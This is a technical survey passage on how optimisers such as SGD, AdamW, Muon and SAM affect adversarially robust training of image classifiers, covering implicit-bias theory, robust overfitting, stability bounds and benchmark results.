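| spectral | −UVᵀ | Muon without momentum |

With β₁ and β₂ set to zero, Adam's m/√v is exactly sign(g). The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) derives the last row of the table for Shampoo, an older optimiser that takes the same step if it doesn't accumulate past gradients. For a network with several layers, *Flavors of Margin* (2024) gives the corresponding norm as the largest spectral norm of any layer.

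Sign descent and Muon can take very different steps for the same gradient matrix. If all entries of a 512-by-512 gradient are equal and the learning rate is 1, sign descent changes every weight by 1, a step with a spectral norm of 512. Muon changes every weight by 1/512, a step with a spectral norm of 1.

### Matching the optimiser to the attack

When a linear classifier can resist every allowed attack on the training data, many weight settings bring the robust loss close to zero, and the optimiser determines which one training moves towards. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* that, with the exponential loss and infinitesimally small steps, steepest descent in a given norm converges in direction to the weights with the smallest such norm that give every attacked example a score of at least 1.

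For a single example (1, 0.6) with label 1 and ε = 0.2, the attack changes the input to (0.8, 0.4) when both weights are positive. The three methods approach the following directions, scaled so that the score under attack is 1.

| Method | Weights | Smallest l-infinity change that reaches the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (1.25, 0) | 1.00 |
| Gradient descent | (1, 0.5) | 0.87 |
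| Sign descent | (0.83, 0.83) | 0.80 |

All three drive the robust training loss to zero, but coordinate descent leaves the largest margin for error on new inputs. An l-infinity attacker lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, so an optimiser that tends towards weights with a small l1 norm helps. *The best algorithm for adversarial training* states the general rule for linear models as steepest descent in the dual norm of the attack.

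*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) shows that, in ordinary training on separable data, sign descent finds the classifier most robust to l1 attacks, gradient descent the one most robust to l2 attacks, and coordinate descent the one most robust to l-infinity attacks. So although sign descent, a relative of Adam, is steepest descent in the l-infinity norm, this result is not a reason to use it against l-infinity attacks.

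In simulations by Tsilivis and colleagues, coordinate descent and gradient descent generalised about equally well without an attacker. Under l-infinity attacks with few training examples, coordinate descent's robust generalisation gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy, both under attack) was more than 20 percentage points smaller than gradient descent's. Coordinate descent lost this advantage when the correct labels depended on many coordinates but each input had only a few nonzero coordinates.

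The advantage also disappears at the largest ε that leaves the data separable, because only one direction still separates the data. In the two-coordinate example, all three methods already give the same result once ε exceeds 0.6, because the attacker can reverse the second coordinate.

The way a model is parameterised can have the same effect as the choice of optimiser. Tsilivis and colleagues replaced each weight wⱼ of a linear classifier with uⱼ² − vⱼ² and trained u and v by plain gradient descent. The model can still represent the same classifiers, but training now favours those with a small l1 norm. The proof guarantees only convergence to a stationary point of the corresponding norm-minimisation problem.

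The neural network experiments compared gradient descent only with sign descent, which proved easier to train than the other alternatives, so the prediction about coordinate descent remains untested there. In networks with one hidden layer that distinguished handwritten 2s from 7s at ε = 0.2, both methods reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but sign descent was 4.11 points better on average on test images. In convolutional networks, gradient descent did better. The optimiser evidently matters in both cases, but the theory for linear models does not predict which one will do better.

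### Comparisons from 2020 to 2022

*Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Khoury, 2020) analyses a linear regression problem in which the first coordinate equals the label and most of the others are useless. As the number of examples grows, the smallest l-infinity change that flips a correct prediction approaches 1/4 after ordinary training with SGD, but shrinks to zero with adaptive methods such as Adam.

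Adversarial training can remove such differences. Khoury also proved that for a linear model with squared loss and an l2 attack, exactly one set of weights minimises the loss for every ε except possibly one. Any optimiser that converges to the minimum then finds the same weights, so the choice of optimiser affects only the speed of convergence. This doesn't contradict Tsilivis and colleagues, because the exponential loss has no finite minimum on robustly separable data.

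Khoury tuned each optimiser's learning rate on 5,000 held-out images, but tried fewer values for adversarial training because each run took so long. Khoury scored each network by its accuracy under attack, averaged over all radii from zero to a fixed maximum. After l-infinity training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this average was 26% for SGD with momentum, 23% for Adam and 22% for RMSprop, an older method related to Adam. On MNIST, accuracy at the single radius ε = 0.3 was 91.5% for SGD and 83.5% for Adagrad, another adaptive method.

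Pang and colleagues found a similar order on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent under AutoAttack.

| Network | SGD with momentum | Nesterov | Adam | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 48.51 | 48.22 | 44.04 | 42.39 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 52.19 | 51.93 | 46.52 | 45.79 |

ResNet-18 was slightly more accurate on clean images with Adam (83.20%) than with SGD (82.52%), so Adam's lower robustness does not reflect a general failure to train. But the comparison may have disadvantaged AdamW, which had a starting learning rate of 0.0001, compared with 0.1 for SGD. If AdamW kept the default weight decay of 0.0005, the decay shrank the weights at each update by a thousandth as much as under SGD, or less once momentum is counted. Small changes in weight decay can lower robust accuracy by several points.

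*AdamP* (Heo, Chun and colleagues, 2020) addresses the extra weight growth that momentum causes in networks with batch normalisation. Multiplying the weights before a batch-normalisation layer by ten does not change the network's output, so only their direction matters. About 95% of the weights in ResNet-18 have this property. As such weights grow, a step of fixed length turns them less. The gradient is perpendicular to the weights, but the momentum direction usually is not, which makes the weights grow faster. If the updates have the same lengths with and without momentum, a momentum coefficient of β = 0.9 multiplies the growth of the squared length by up to 19. AdamP removes the part of each update that points along the weights and otherwise works like Adam.

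In adversarial training at ε = 4/255, AdamP converged in less than half as many passes over the training data as Adam. At 8/255, it raised accuracy on attacked test images from 39.48% to 42.42%, and on clean images from 69.76% to 85.74%. Both optimisers used a learning rate of 0.01, which is high for Adam. Pang and colleagues used Adam with a rate of 0.0001 on the same kind of network and reached 52.54% under ten-step PGD. The attacks and training details differ, but the 13-point gap between the two Adam results is much larger than AdamP's gain over Adam, so AdamP may mainly have improved on a poorly tuned baseline. AdamP's 42.42% is also below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017.

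The ranking of optimisers can also depend on the architecture and the learning-rate schedule. In *RobustART* (2021), a general robustness benchmark, AdamW usually made ResNets less robust than SGD did, but one small MobileNetV3 network had 21.6% accuracy under l-infinity PGD with AdamW and 11.4% with SGD. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) tested each optimiser with two schedules. SGD worked better with a learning rate that dropped in steps than with one that rose and fell in a cycle, and the reverse was true for AdamW. With the better schedule for each, SGD gave the vision transformer ViT-B 2.90 points more robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than AdamW did.

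### Muon's limit on the weights

Yan and colleagues brought Muon into this comparison in May 2026, with both a theory and a large set of experiments. Their main theorem follows from the update rule. The orthogonalised step has spectral norm at most 1 + e, where e is the error of the approximation, so

‖new W‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)‖W‖ + η(1 + e).

Weight decay shrinks the spectral norm, and each step can increase it by only a limited amount, so the norm can never exceed the larger of its starting value and (1 + e)/λ, which is about 2,200 for λ = 0.0005. In the experiments, the largest norms ranged from about 1 to 55.

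They present the ceiling as a guarantee of stability, not a certificate of robustness. The usual bound on a network's sensitivity is the product of its layers' spectral norms, and for 18 layers at the ceiling that bound would have about 60 digits. For the vision transformers, adding up the steps gives a tighter limit. At the stated learning rate of 0.001 and its later reductions, all the steps together can raise a norm by only about 14.

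The theorem also separates Muon from AdamW less sharply than the paper suggests, because AdamW's steps are bounded too. The paper states that AdamW can amplify an update without bound when v is close to zero, but v is only small if recent gradients were small, and then m is small too. With the usual settings, the ratio m/√v never exceeds about 7.3. For a large matrix, the resulting limit on AdamW's steps is still thousands of times higher than Muon's.

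Spectral norms are a poor guide to robustness in networks with batch normalisation, because the output of these networks does not depend on the scale of most weights. On PreActResNet-18, an 11-million-weight network, AdamW had the smallest spectral norms of the three optimisers but the lowest robust accuracy.

The condition number of a matrix, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest, does not change when the matrix is rescaled. On PreActResNet-18 it averaged about 5 per layer with Muon, similar to SGD, but grew to about 50 within 30 epochs with AdamW. SGD and Muon also produced more robust networks than AdamW, but this is only a correlation across three optimisers on one architecture.

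### Results of the Muon study

Yan and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10, each for 100 passes with ten-step AutoPGD attacks and minibatches of 128. They trained separately against l-infinity, l1 and l2 attacks, and against a mixture of l-infinity and l1. The table gives accuracy in percent under l-infinity attack, after l-infinity training at ε = 8/255, for the best checkpoint of each run.

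| Network | Weights | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 45.81 | 39.64 | 43.86 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 44.11 | 42.47 | 46.71 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 193 million | 41.12 | 42.59 | 46.58 |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 30.97 | 12.12 | 30.36 |
| ViT-L | 303 million | 34.26 | 12.85 | 31.79 |

Muon does best on the two wide convolutional networks and SGD on the other three models, though the difference on ViT-B is close to the sampling error of a 10,000-image test set. AdamW nearly fails on the transformers (random guessing would give 10% accuracy).

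Muon barely slowed training, because computing the attack takes most of the training time. An l-infinity run on WideResNet-34-20 took 51 hours 47 minutes with SGD and 52 hours 29 minutes with Muon. For the same reason, SAM's second gradient adds proportionally less time than in ordinary training. In one comparison, SAM took 12% longer than Muon.

After l-infinity training, Muon scored slightly more than SAM on WideResNet-34-10 (46.71% against 46.08%) and led by more on ViT-B (30.36% against 28.08%). SAM did better in most other settings. After mixed training on WideResNet-34-10, for example, it classified 40.64% of images correctly under both kinds of attack, compared with 37.89% for Muon. After l2 training on ViT-B, SAM's accuracy under l2 attack was 55.97%, compared with 41.01% for Muon.

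In a pilot on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 against the mixture of attacks and tested it on 2,000 images. SGD gave the highest accuracy under l-infinity attack, at 22.22%, compared with 19.04% for Muon and 7.62% for AdamW. SGD worked with a learning rate of 1.0, while the other two needed 0.0001. Yan and colleagues suspect that Muon needs more careful tuning at this scale and do not regard the result as final.

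### Faster fitting without higher robust accuracy

On all five CIFAR-10 networks, the training loss under attack fell faster and more smoothly with Muon than with SGD or AdamW. This is the clearest evidence in the study that the optimiser affects convergence. Muon's advantage did not reliably carry over to test images, where SGD's best checkpoint was more robust than Muon's on three of the five networks.

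Yan and colleagues explain the speed with a second theorem. It assumes that the loss is smooth with constant L, which often fails under l-infinity attack. Ignoring momentum and approximation errors, a Muon step on one matrix lowers the loss by at least

η‖G‖* − Lη²r/2,

where r is the rank of the gradient matrix G and ‖G‖*, the nuclear norm, is the sum of its singular values. They describe this guarantee as larger than SGD's because the nuclear norm adds up all the singular values.

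That comparison leaves out the length of the step. For singular values of 3 and 1, with the best η for each optimiser, the guaranteed decrease is 4/L for Muon and 5/L for SGD under the same assumption. SGD's guarantee is never smaller than Muon's. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* provides a better argument for Muon. It bounds the squared loss of a linear predictor using the spectral norm of the weight change, and Muon's direction minimises that bound. Whether Muon is faster therefore depends on which norm better describes the curvature of the loss, and ordinary smoothness does not determine that.

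Yan and colleagues also ran all three optimisers on PreActResNet-18 with the same learning rate of 0.01, and the loss again fell fastest with Muon. They acknowledge that equal learning rates do not produce equal step sizes. For a 512-by-512 matrix, an exact Muon step at this rate has length 0.23 whatever the size of the gradient. SGD with momentum 0.9 takes a step that long only if the gradient is steady and about 2.3 in length.

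They also report that Muon reached 40–44% accuracy under the combined l-infinity and l1 attacks after 10 to 15 passes, and that it can match SGD in about a third of the training time. At that point SGD was still at its highest learning rate, which first dropped after 33 passes, so a fair test of short training would also give SGD a shorter schedule. The 40–44% range is also hard to reconcile with the main results, where Muon's best checkpoint on this network scores 39.27% under the combined attacks. A smaller validation set or a weaker attack during training could explain the difference.

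### Was the comparison fair?

The paper gives one starting learning rate for all convolutional networks, 1.0, and one for the transformers, 0.001. It reports no separate search for each optimiser, only a lower rate and stronger weight decay to stabilise AdamW on ViT-L. A rate of 1.0 produces very different step sizes in the three methods. AdamW would move a weight with a steady gradient by about 1 per update, far more than the typical size of a starting weight, so the AdamW runs on convolutional networks either used a smaller rate that the paper does not give or were at a severe disadvantage from the start.

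SGD also seems poorly tuned in the Muon study. Its robust accuracy falls from 45.81% to 41.12% as the convolutional networks get larger, whereas Pang and colleagues found that robust accuracy rises with size. Their WideResNet-34-10, trained using SGD with an initial learning rate of 0.1, reached 52.19% under AutoAttack, eight points above the Muon study's SGD result and more than five above its Muon result. The two studies use the same network, ε, weight decay and batch size, but different learning rates and schedules. Muon's 2.6-point lead on this network could disappear if SGD were better tuned, although tuning might improve Muon too.

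The near-failure of AdamW on ViT-B also seems to be due to its settings. It trails SGD there by almost 19 points, compared with 2.90 in the 2022 study that gave each optimiser a suitable schedule. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) had already warned that an unsuitable recipe gives the false impression that these networks cannot learn under attack.

The choice of checkpoints further distorts some results. Yan and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its accuracy under l-infinity attack on a small validation set, even when they had trained against another attack. For SGD on WideResNet-34-10 after l1 training, the selected checkpoint had 33.27% accuracy under l1 attack, while the last one had 51.04%. Muon's lead over SGD under l1 attack is 20 points at the selected checkpoints and 7 at the last ones. The l-infinity results avoid this mismatch, but the tables do not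 show variation between repeated runs.

The additional attacks add little support. For all three optimisers, the AutoAttack accuracies on WideResNet-34-10 are identical to those in the main table, which the paper says came from AutoPGD. AutoAttack combines two versions of AutoPGD with two other attacks, so the exact agreement suggests that both tables report the same test. PGD with 100 steps was meant as a stronger check, but it left SGD's accuracy at 46.53%, above the 44.11% in the main test. In a transfer test, which used perturbations made for an undefended network, Muon led SGD by 3.5 points, but it was already 3.1 points ahead on clean images.

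## Why a lower training loss can mean worse robustness on new data

A lower training loss can accompany worse test robustness within a single run as well as between optimisers. Once robust overfitting begins, reducing the training loss further makes the network less robust on new images.

### The best checkpoint and the last one

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) gave the first systematic account of this effect. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues at ε = 8/255, reducing the learning rate after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Accuracy under l-infinity attack declined in the same way on other datasets.

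| Dataset | ε | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

Lowering the learning rate more smoothly gave smoother curves, but accuracy reached a lower peak and still declined afterwards. With larger networks, accuracy peaked higher and then declined too.

The best remedy was early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint that does best on held-out images. Using 1,000 held-out images to choose the checkpoint gave a PreActResNet-18 53.1% robust accuracy, close to the 53.3% of its best checkpoint. Hiding patches of the training images gave 51.2% at the end of training, and blending pairs of images gave 50.9%. Only early stopping combined with extra images did clearly better, at 59.8%.

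Early stopping also accounted for progress that researchers had credited to new methods. TRADES, a training loss that penalises changes in the prediction under attack, had a reported accuracy of 56.6%. With the same network and test attack, Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% by stopping ordinary PGD training early.

The optimiser comparison by Yan and colleagues shows that the problem persists in 2026. These are their results, in percent, for WideResNet-34-10 after L-infinity training.

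| Optimiser | Clean, best | Clean, last | Under attack, best | Under attack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 80.02 | 82.50 | 44.11 | 37.23 |
| AdamW | 69.92 | 72.39 | 42.47 | 41.38 |
| Muon | 83.16 | 85.96 | 46.71 | 43.81 |
| SAM | 80.53 | 81.84 | 46.08 | 46.20 |

SGD beats AdamW at the best checkpoint but trails it by four points at the last, so their ranking depends on when training stops. The size of an optimiser's decline can also vary with the network. Muon lost 2.9 points here, gained 0.2 on the larger WideResNet-34-20, and lost 10.4 on the vision transformer ViT-B. SAM did not decline on either network that Yan and colleagues trained with it.

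### How far one example can move the weights

*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) connects robust overfitting to the kinks in the robust loss. It uses uniform stability, which measures how much the trained model depends on any single training example. Suppose two training runs make the same random choices but use datasets that differ in one example. If the expected robust loss on any input never differs between the two runs by more than s, then the expected robust loss on new data exceeds the robust training loss by at most s. This holds because a training example differs from a new one only in that training has used it, and replacing one example measures the effect of that use.

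Suppose each update uses one randomly chosen example and the loss is convex in the weights. On average, one update in n uses the swapped example. In that update, the two runs follow different gradients, each with norm at most L_θ, so the distance between their weights can grow by up to 2ηL_θ.

All other updates use the same example in both runs. If the loss is smooth and η is at most 1/L_θθ, such an update never moves the runs further apart. Under attack, however, the worst perturbation may differ between the two runs. The resulting gradient jumps of up to 2εL_θx mean that each shared update can add up to 2ηεL_θx to the distance. After T updates,

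expected generalisation gap ≤ L_θ (2εL_θx + 2L_θ/n) ηT.

More data shrinks the second term in the brackets but not the first. An imperfect attack replaces ε with ε + Δε, where Δε is the largest distance between the perturbation found and the worst one. That distance is at most 2ε, so a weak attack does not change how the bound grows.

Xiao and colleagues also construct a convex problem on which the distance between the runs grows at least in proportion to ε√T. They conclude that robust test accuracy falls at a rate of at least order ε√T and at most order εT. When they trained networks at a fixed learning rate of 0.01, accuracy fell faster for larger ε. The decline looked closer to linear in T at small ε and closer to √T at large ε. They don't explain this difference.

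For convex losses, a bound that grows linearly in T overestimates the distance between the runs. The inequalities in the proof also imply that a shared update adds at most 8(ηεL_θx)² to the squared distance. Over T updates, these increases contribute a distance of order ηεL_θx√T, which matches the lower bound.

### When to stop, and what averaging does

Adding the usual bound on the training error gives a limit on the total excess robust loss on new data:

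(2εL_θxL_θ + 2L_θ²/n) ηT + D²/(ηT) + ηL_θ².

The first term grows as training continues and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest when

ηT = D / √(2εL_θxL_θ + 2L_θ²/n).

If L_θ = 1, D = 10, n = 50,000, 2εL_θx = 0.02 and η = 0.1, the best stopping time is about 700 updates, compared with about 15,800 without an attack. Nobody knows these constants for a real network, so one has to use a validation set to decide when to stop.

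In this bound, halving η and doubling T leaves the first two terms unchanged. With the tighter √T rate, the same change cuts the part due to kinks by 29%, because smaller steps overshoot less. In convex theory, many small steps are therefore better than fewer large ones, provided training still stops in time.

A cyclic schedule raises the learning rate linearly from zero to a peak and then lowers it back to zero. If the peak is 2η, the learning rates over T updates add up to ηT, the same as with a constant η. The schedule therefore improves the stability bound only if it allows training to finish in fewer updates, which makes it a form of early stopping.

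Averaging the weights over the run tightens the stability bound. If the distance between the two runs grows linearly, the distance between their averages is at most half the final distance, so the bound on the generalisation gap halves. The bound on the training error stays the same. If the part due to kinks grows as √T, averaging reduces it by only a third.

### Training towards a moving anchor

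Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, designed an algorithm to remove the ε term. It keeps a second copy of the weights, u, as an anchor, and solves

min over u of min over w of [ R(w) + (p/2)‖w − u‖² ],

where R is the robust loss averaged over the training set and p sets the strength of the pull towards the anchor. At the solution w equals u, so the minimisers are the same as for the original problem. The algorithm repeats two steps:

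1. With u fixed, run several SGD updates on the bracketed loss, attacking each minibatch as usual.
2. Move the anchor part of the way to the new weights: u ← τu + (1 − τ)w.

In the experiments, τ is (t − 1)/t in round t, so u is the plain average of the weights from all rounds so far.

The inner minimum, as a function of u, is called the Moreau envelope of R. For R(w) = |w|, the inner solution is u after soft-thresholding by 1/p. The envelope is pu²/2 near zero and linear further out, so it doesn't have the kink that |w| has at zero.

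The penalty also makes the inner problem strongly convex if p is large enough. Its exact solution then moves by at most 2L_θ/(np) when one training example changes, even if the loss has kinks. The resulting bound on the generalisation gap has no ε term and shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For non-convex problems, the theorem requires R to become convex after adding a large enough quadratic. This condition holds if the ordinary loss is smooth.

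With this algorithm, robust test accuracy on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 no longer fell late in training. The table gives accuracy in percent under AutoAttack for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with and without extra images that another classifier labelled.

| Method | Ordinary robust loss | TRADES loss |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 50.80 | 51.91 |
| Anchor method | 51.66 | 55.23 |
| SGD, extra data | 58.41 | 59.45 |
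| Anchor method, extra data | 59.14 | 62.76 |

The anchor adds less than one point with the ordinary loss and about 3.3 with TRADES, while the extra data adds about 7.5 in every case. Using both gives almost exactly the sum of the two gains, which fits the idea that they address different terms of the bound.

It is less clear that the penalty itself helps. As p approaches zero, the algorithm becomes ordinary weight averaging, which reaches comparable accuracy in practice, according to the paper. The guarantee also requires SGD to solve the inner problem very accurately. For a convex loss, this takes about n² single-example steps, ignoring constants. That is 2.5 billion steps for CIFAR-10, whereas 200 passes through the data provide 10 million.

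### Bounds that depend on the data

Uniform stability is a worst-case measure over all possible datasets. In *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and Gao (2024) instead average over datasets drawn from the real distribution. For convex losses, their bound depends on the variance of the gradients and on how far the robust loss on new data at the initial weights is above the lowest achievable. For non-convex losses, it also depends on the curvature at the initial weights, which suggests starting from weights with a low robust loss in a flat region.

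In the convex case, this refinement improves only the terms divided by n. The εηT term is unchanged and dominates when n is large. The main theorems also cover only a single pass through the data, while robust overfitting appears after many passes.

The gap between robust training and test accuracy can be a misleading measure of success. In their experiments, stronger tampering with the CIFAR-100 training and test images narrowed the gap but also lowered robust test accuracy.

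### What the stability account leaves out

The timing of the decline is hard to reconcile with these bounds. One standard schedule uses a learning rate of 0.1 for 100 passes, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50, so about 95% of the total step length comes before the first drop. If the gap followed the bound, most of it would build up in that period, but test accuracy starts to fall only afterwards. A plausible explanation is that large, noisy steps prevent the network from fitting individual training images closely and small steps allow it, an effect the convex bounds do not capture.

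The ε term also cannot be right for very large datasets. Two runs with the same random choices remain identical until they draw the swapped example. With single-example updates, the chance of that within T updates is at most T/n, so for any fixed T the generalisation gap of a bounded loss must vanish as n grows. The published upper bound keeps its ε term in this limit, and the lower bound can hold only when T is at least comparable to n. Training for 200 passes meets that condition, but the bound does not show that robust test error would keep rising with unlimited data, which the 2024 paper suggests it would.

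Another weakness is that ReLU networks violate the assumptions, just as they violate those of the convergence theorems. For these networks, L_θx may not be finite. Wang, Liu and Gao leave the extension to such networks open. The lower bound shows that kinks can cause instability in a constructed problem, but not that they cause the decline in real networks.

Memorisation is another possible explanation. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* cites an earlier finding that a network can reach almost 100% robust accuracy on its training set while doing much worse on test data. Wrong labels could widen this gap. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that an attack at ε = 8/255 sometimes changes a picture so much that its label no longer fits, and they saw preliminary signs that this also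 happens during training. A network can fit such a picture only by memorising it. Kinks and memorisation may both contribute, and no experiment here separates their effects.

### Data, model size and the current record

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is 73.71%, according to the April 2026 version of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the same model first. A modified version of that model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a stronger test.

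Bartoldson and colleagues trained the record model, a WideResNet-94-16, using ordinary SGD with Nesterov momentum, a cyclic learning rate and weight averaging. The model stood out for its 300 million synthetic training images and carefully chosen size. When every update uses new images, the loss measured just before the update is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new data, so the training loss cannot keep falling while the test loss rises.

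Some RobustBench entries come from the same paper and differ mainly in data or network size. In a 2020 paper, outside data raised the robust accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 from 57.14% to 65.87%. In a 2021 paper that used a million synthetic images for every network, robust accuracy rose with size, from 56.66% for PreActResNet-18 to 60.73% for WideResNet-28-10 and 64.20% for WideResNet-70-16. Outside data and larger networks each added around eight points in these comparisons, while the per-example gradient cap ENGM improved on SGD by about two points on average.

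Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images,

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and lower image quality raises B and E. With good synthetic images, N and D should grow at about the same rate. Following this rule, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.59%, beating the previous 267-million-weight record holder by almost a point with the same training computation. They used the same optimiser throughout, so the formula gives no estimate of what a better one could add.

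The formula also predicts that accuracy will level off near 90% however large N and D become. Three of the researchers tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that the record model got wrong. Assuming they would have labelled all the others correctly, their average accuracy is 90.46%. Using their answers and GPT-4's, the researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Without those images, the record model's robust accuracy is 79.49%.
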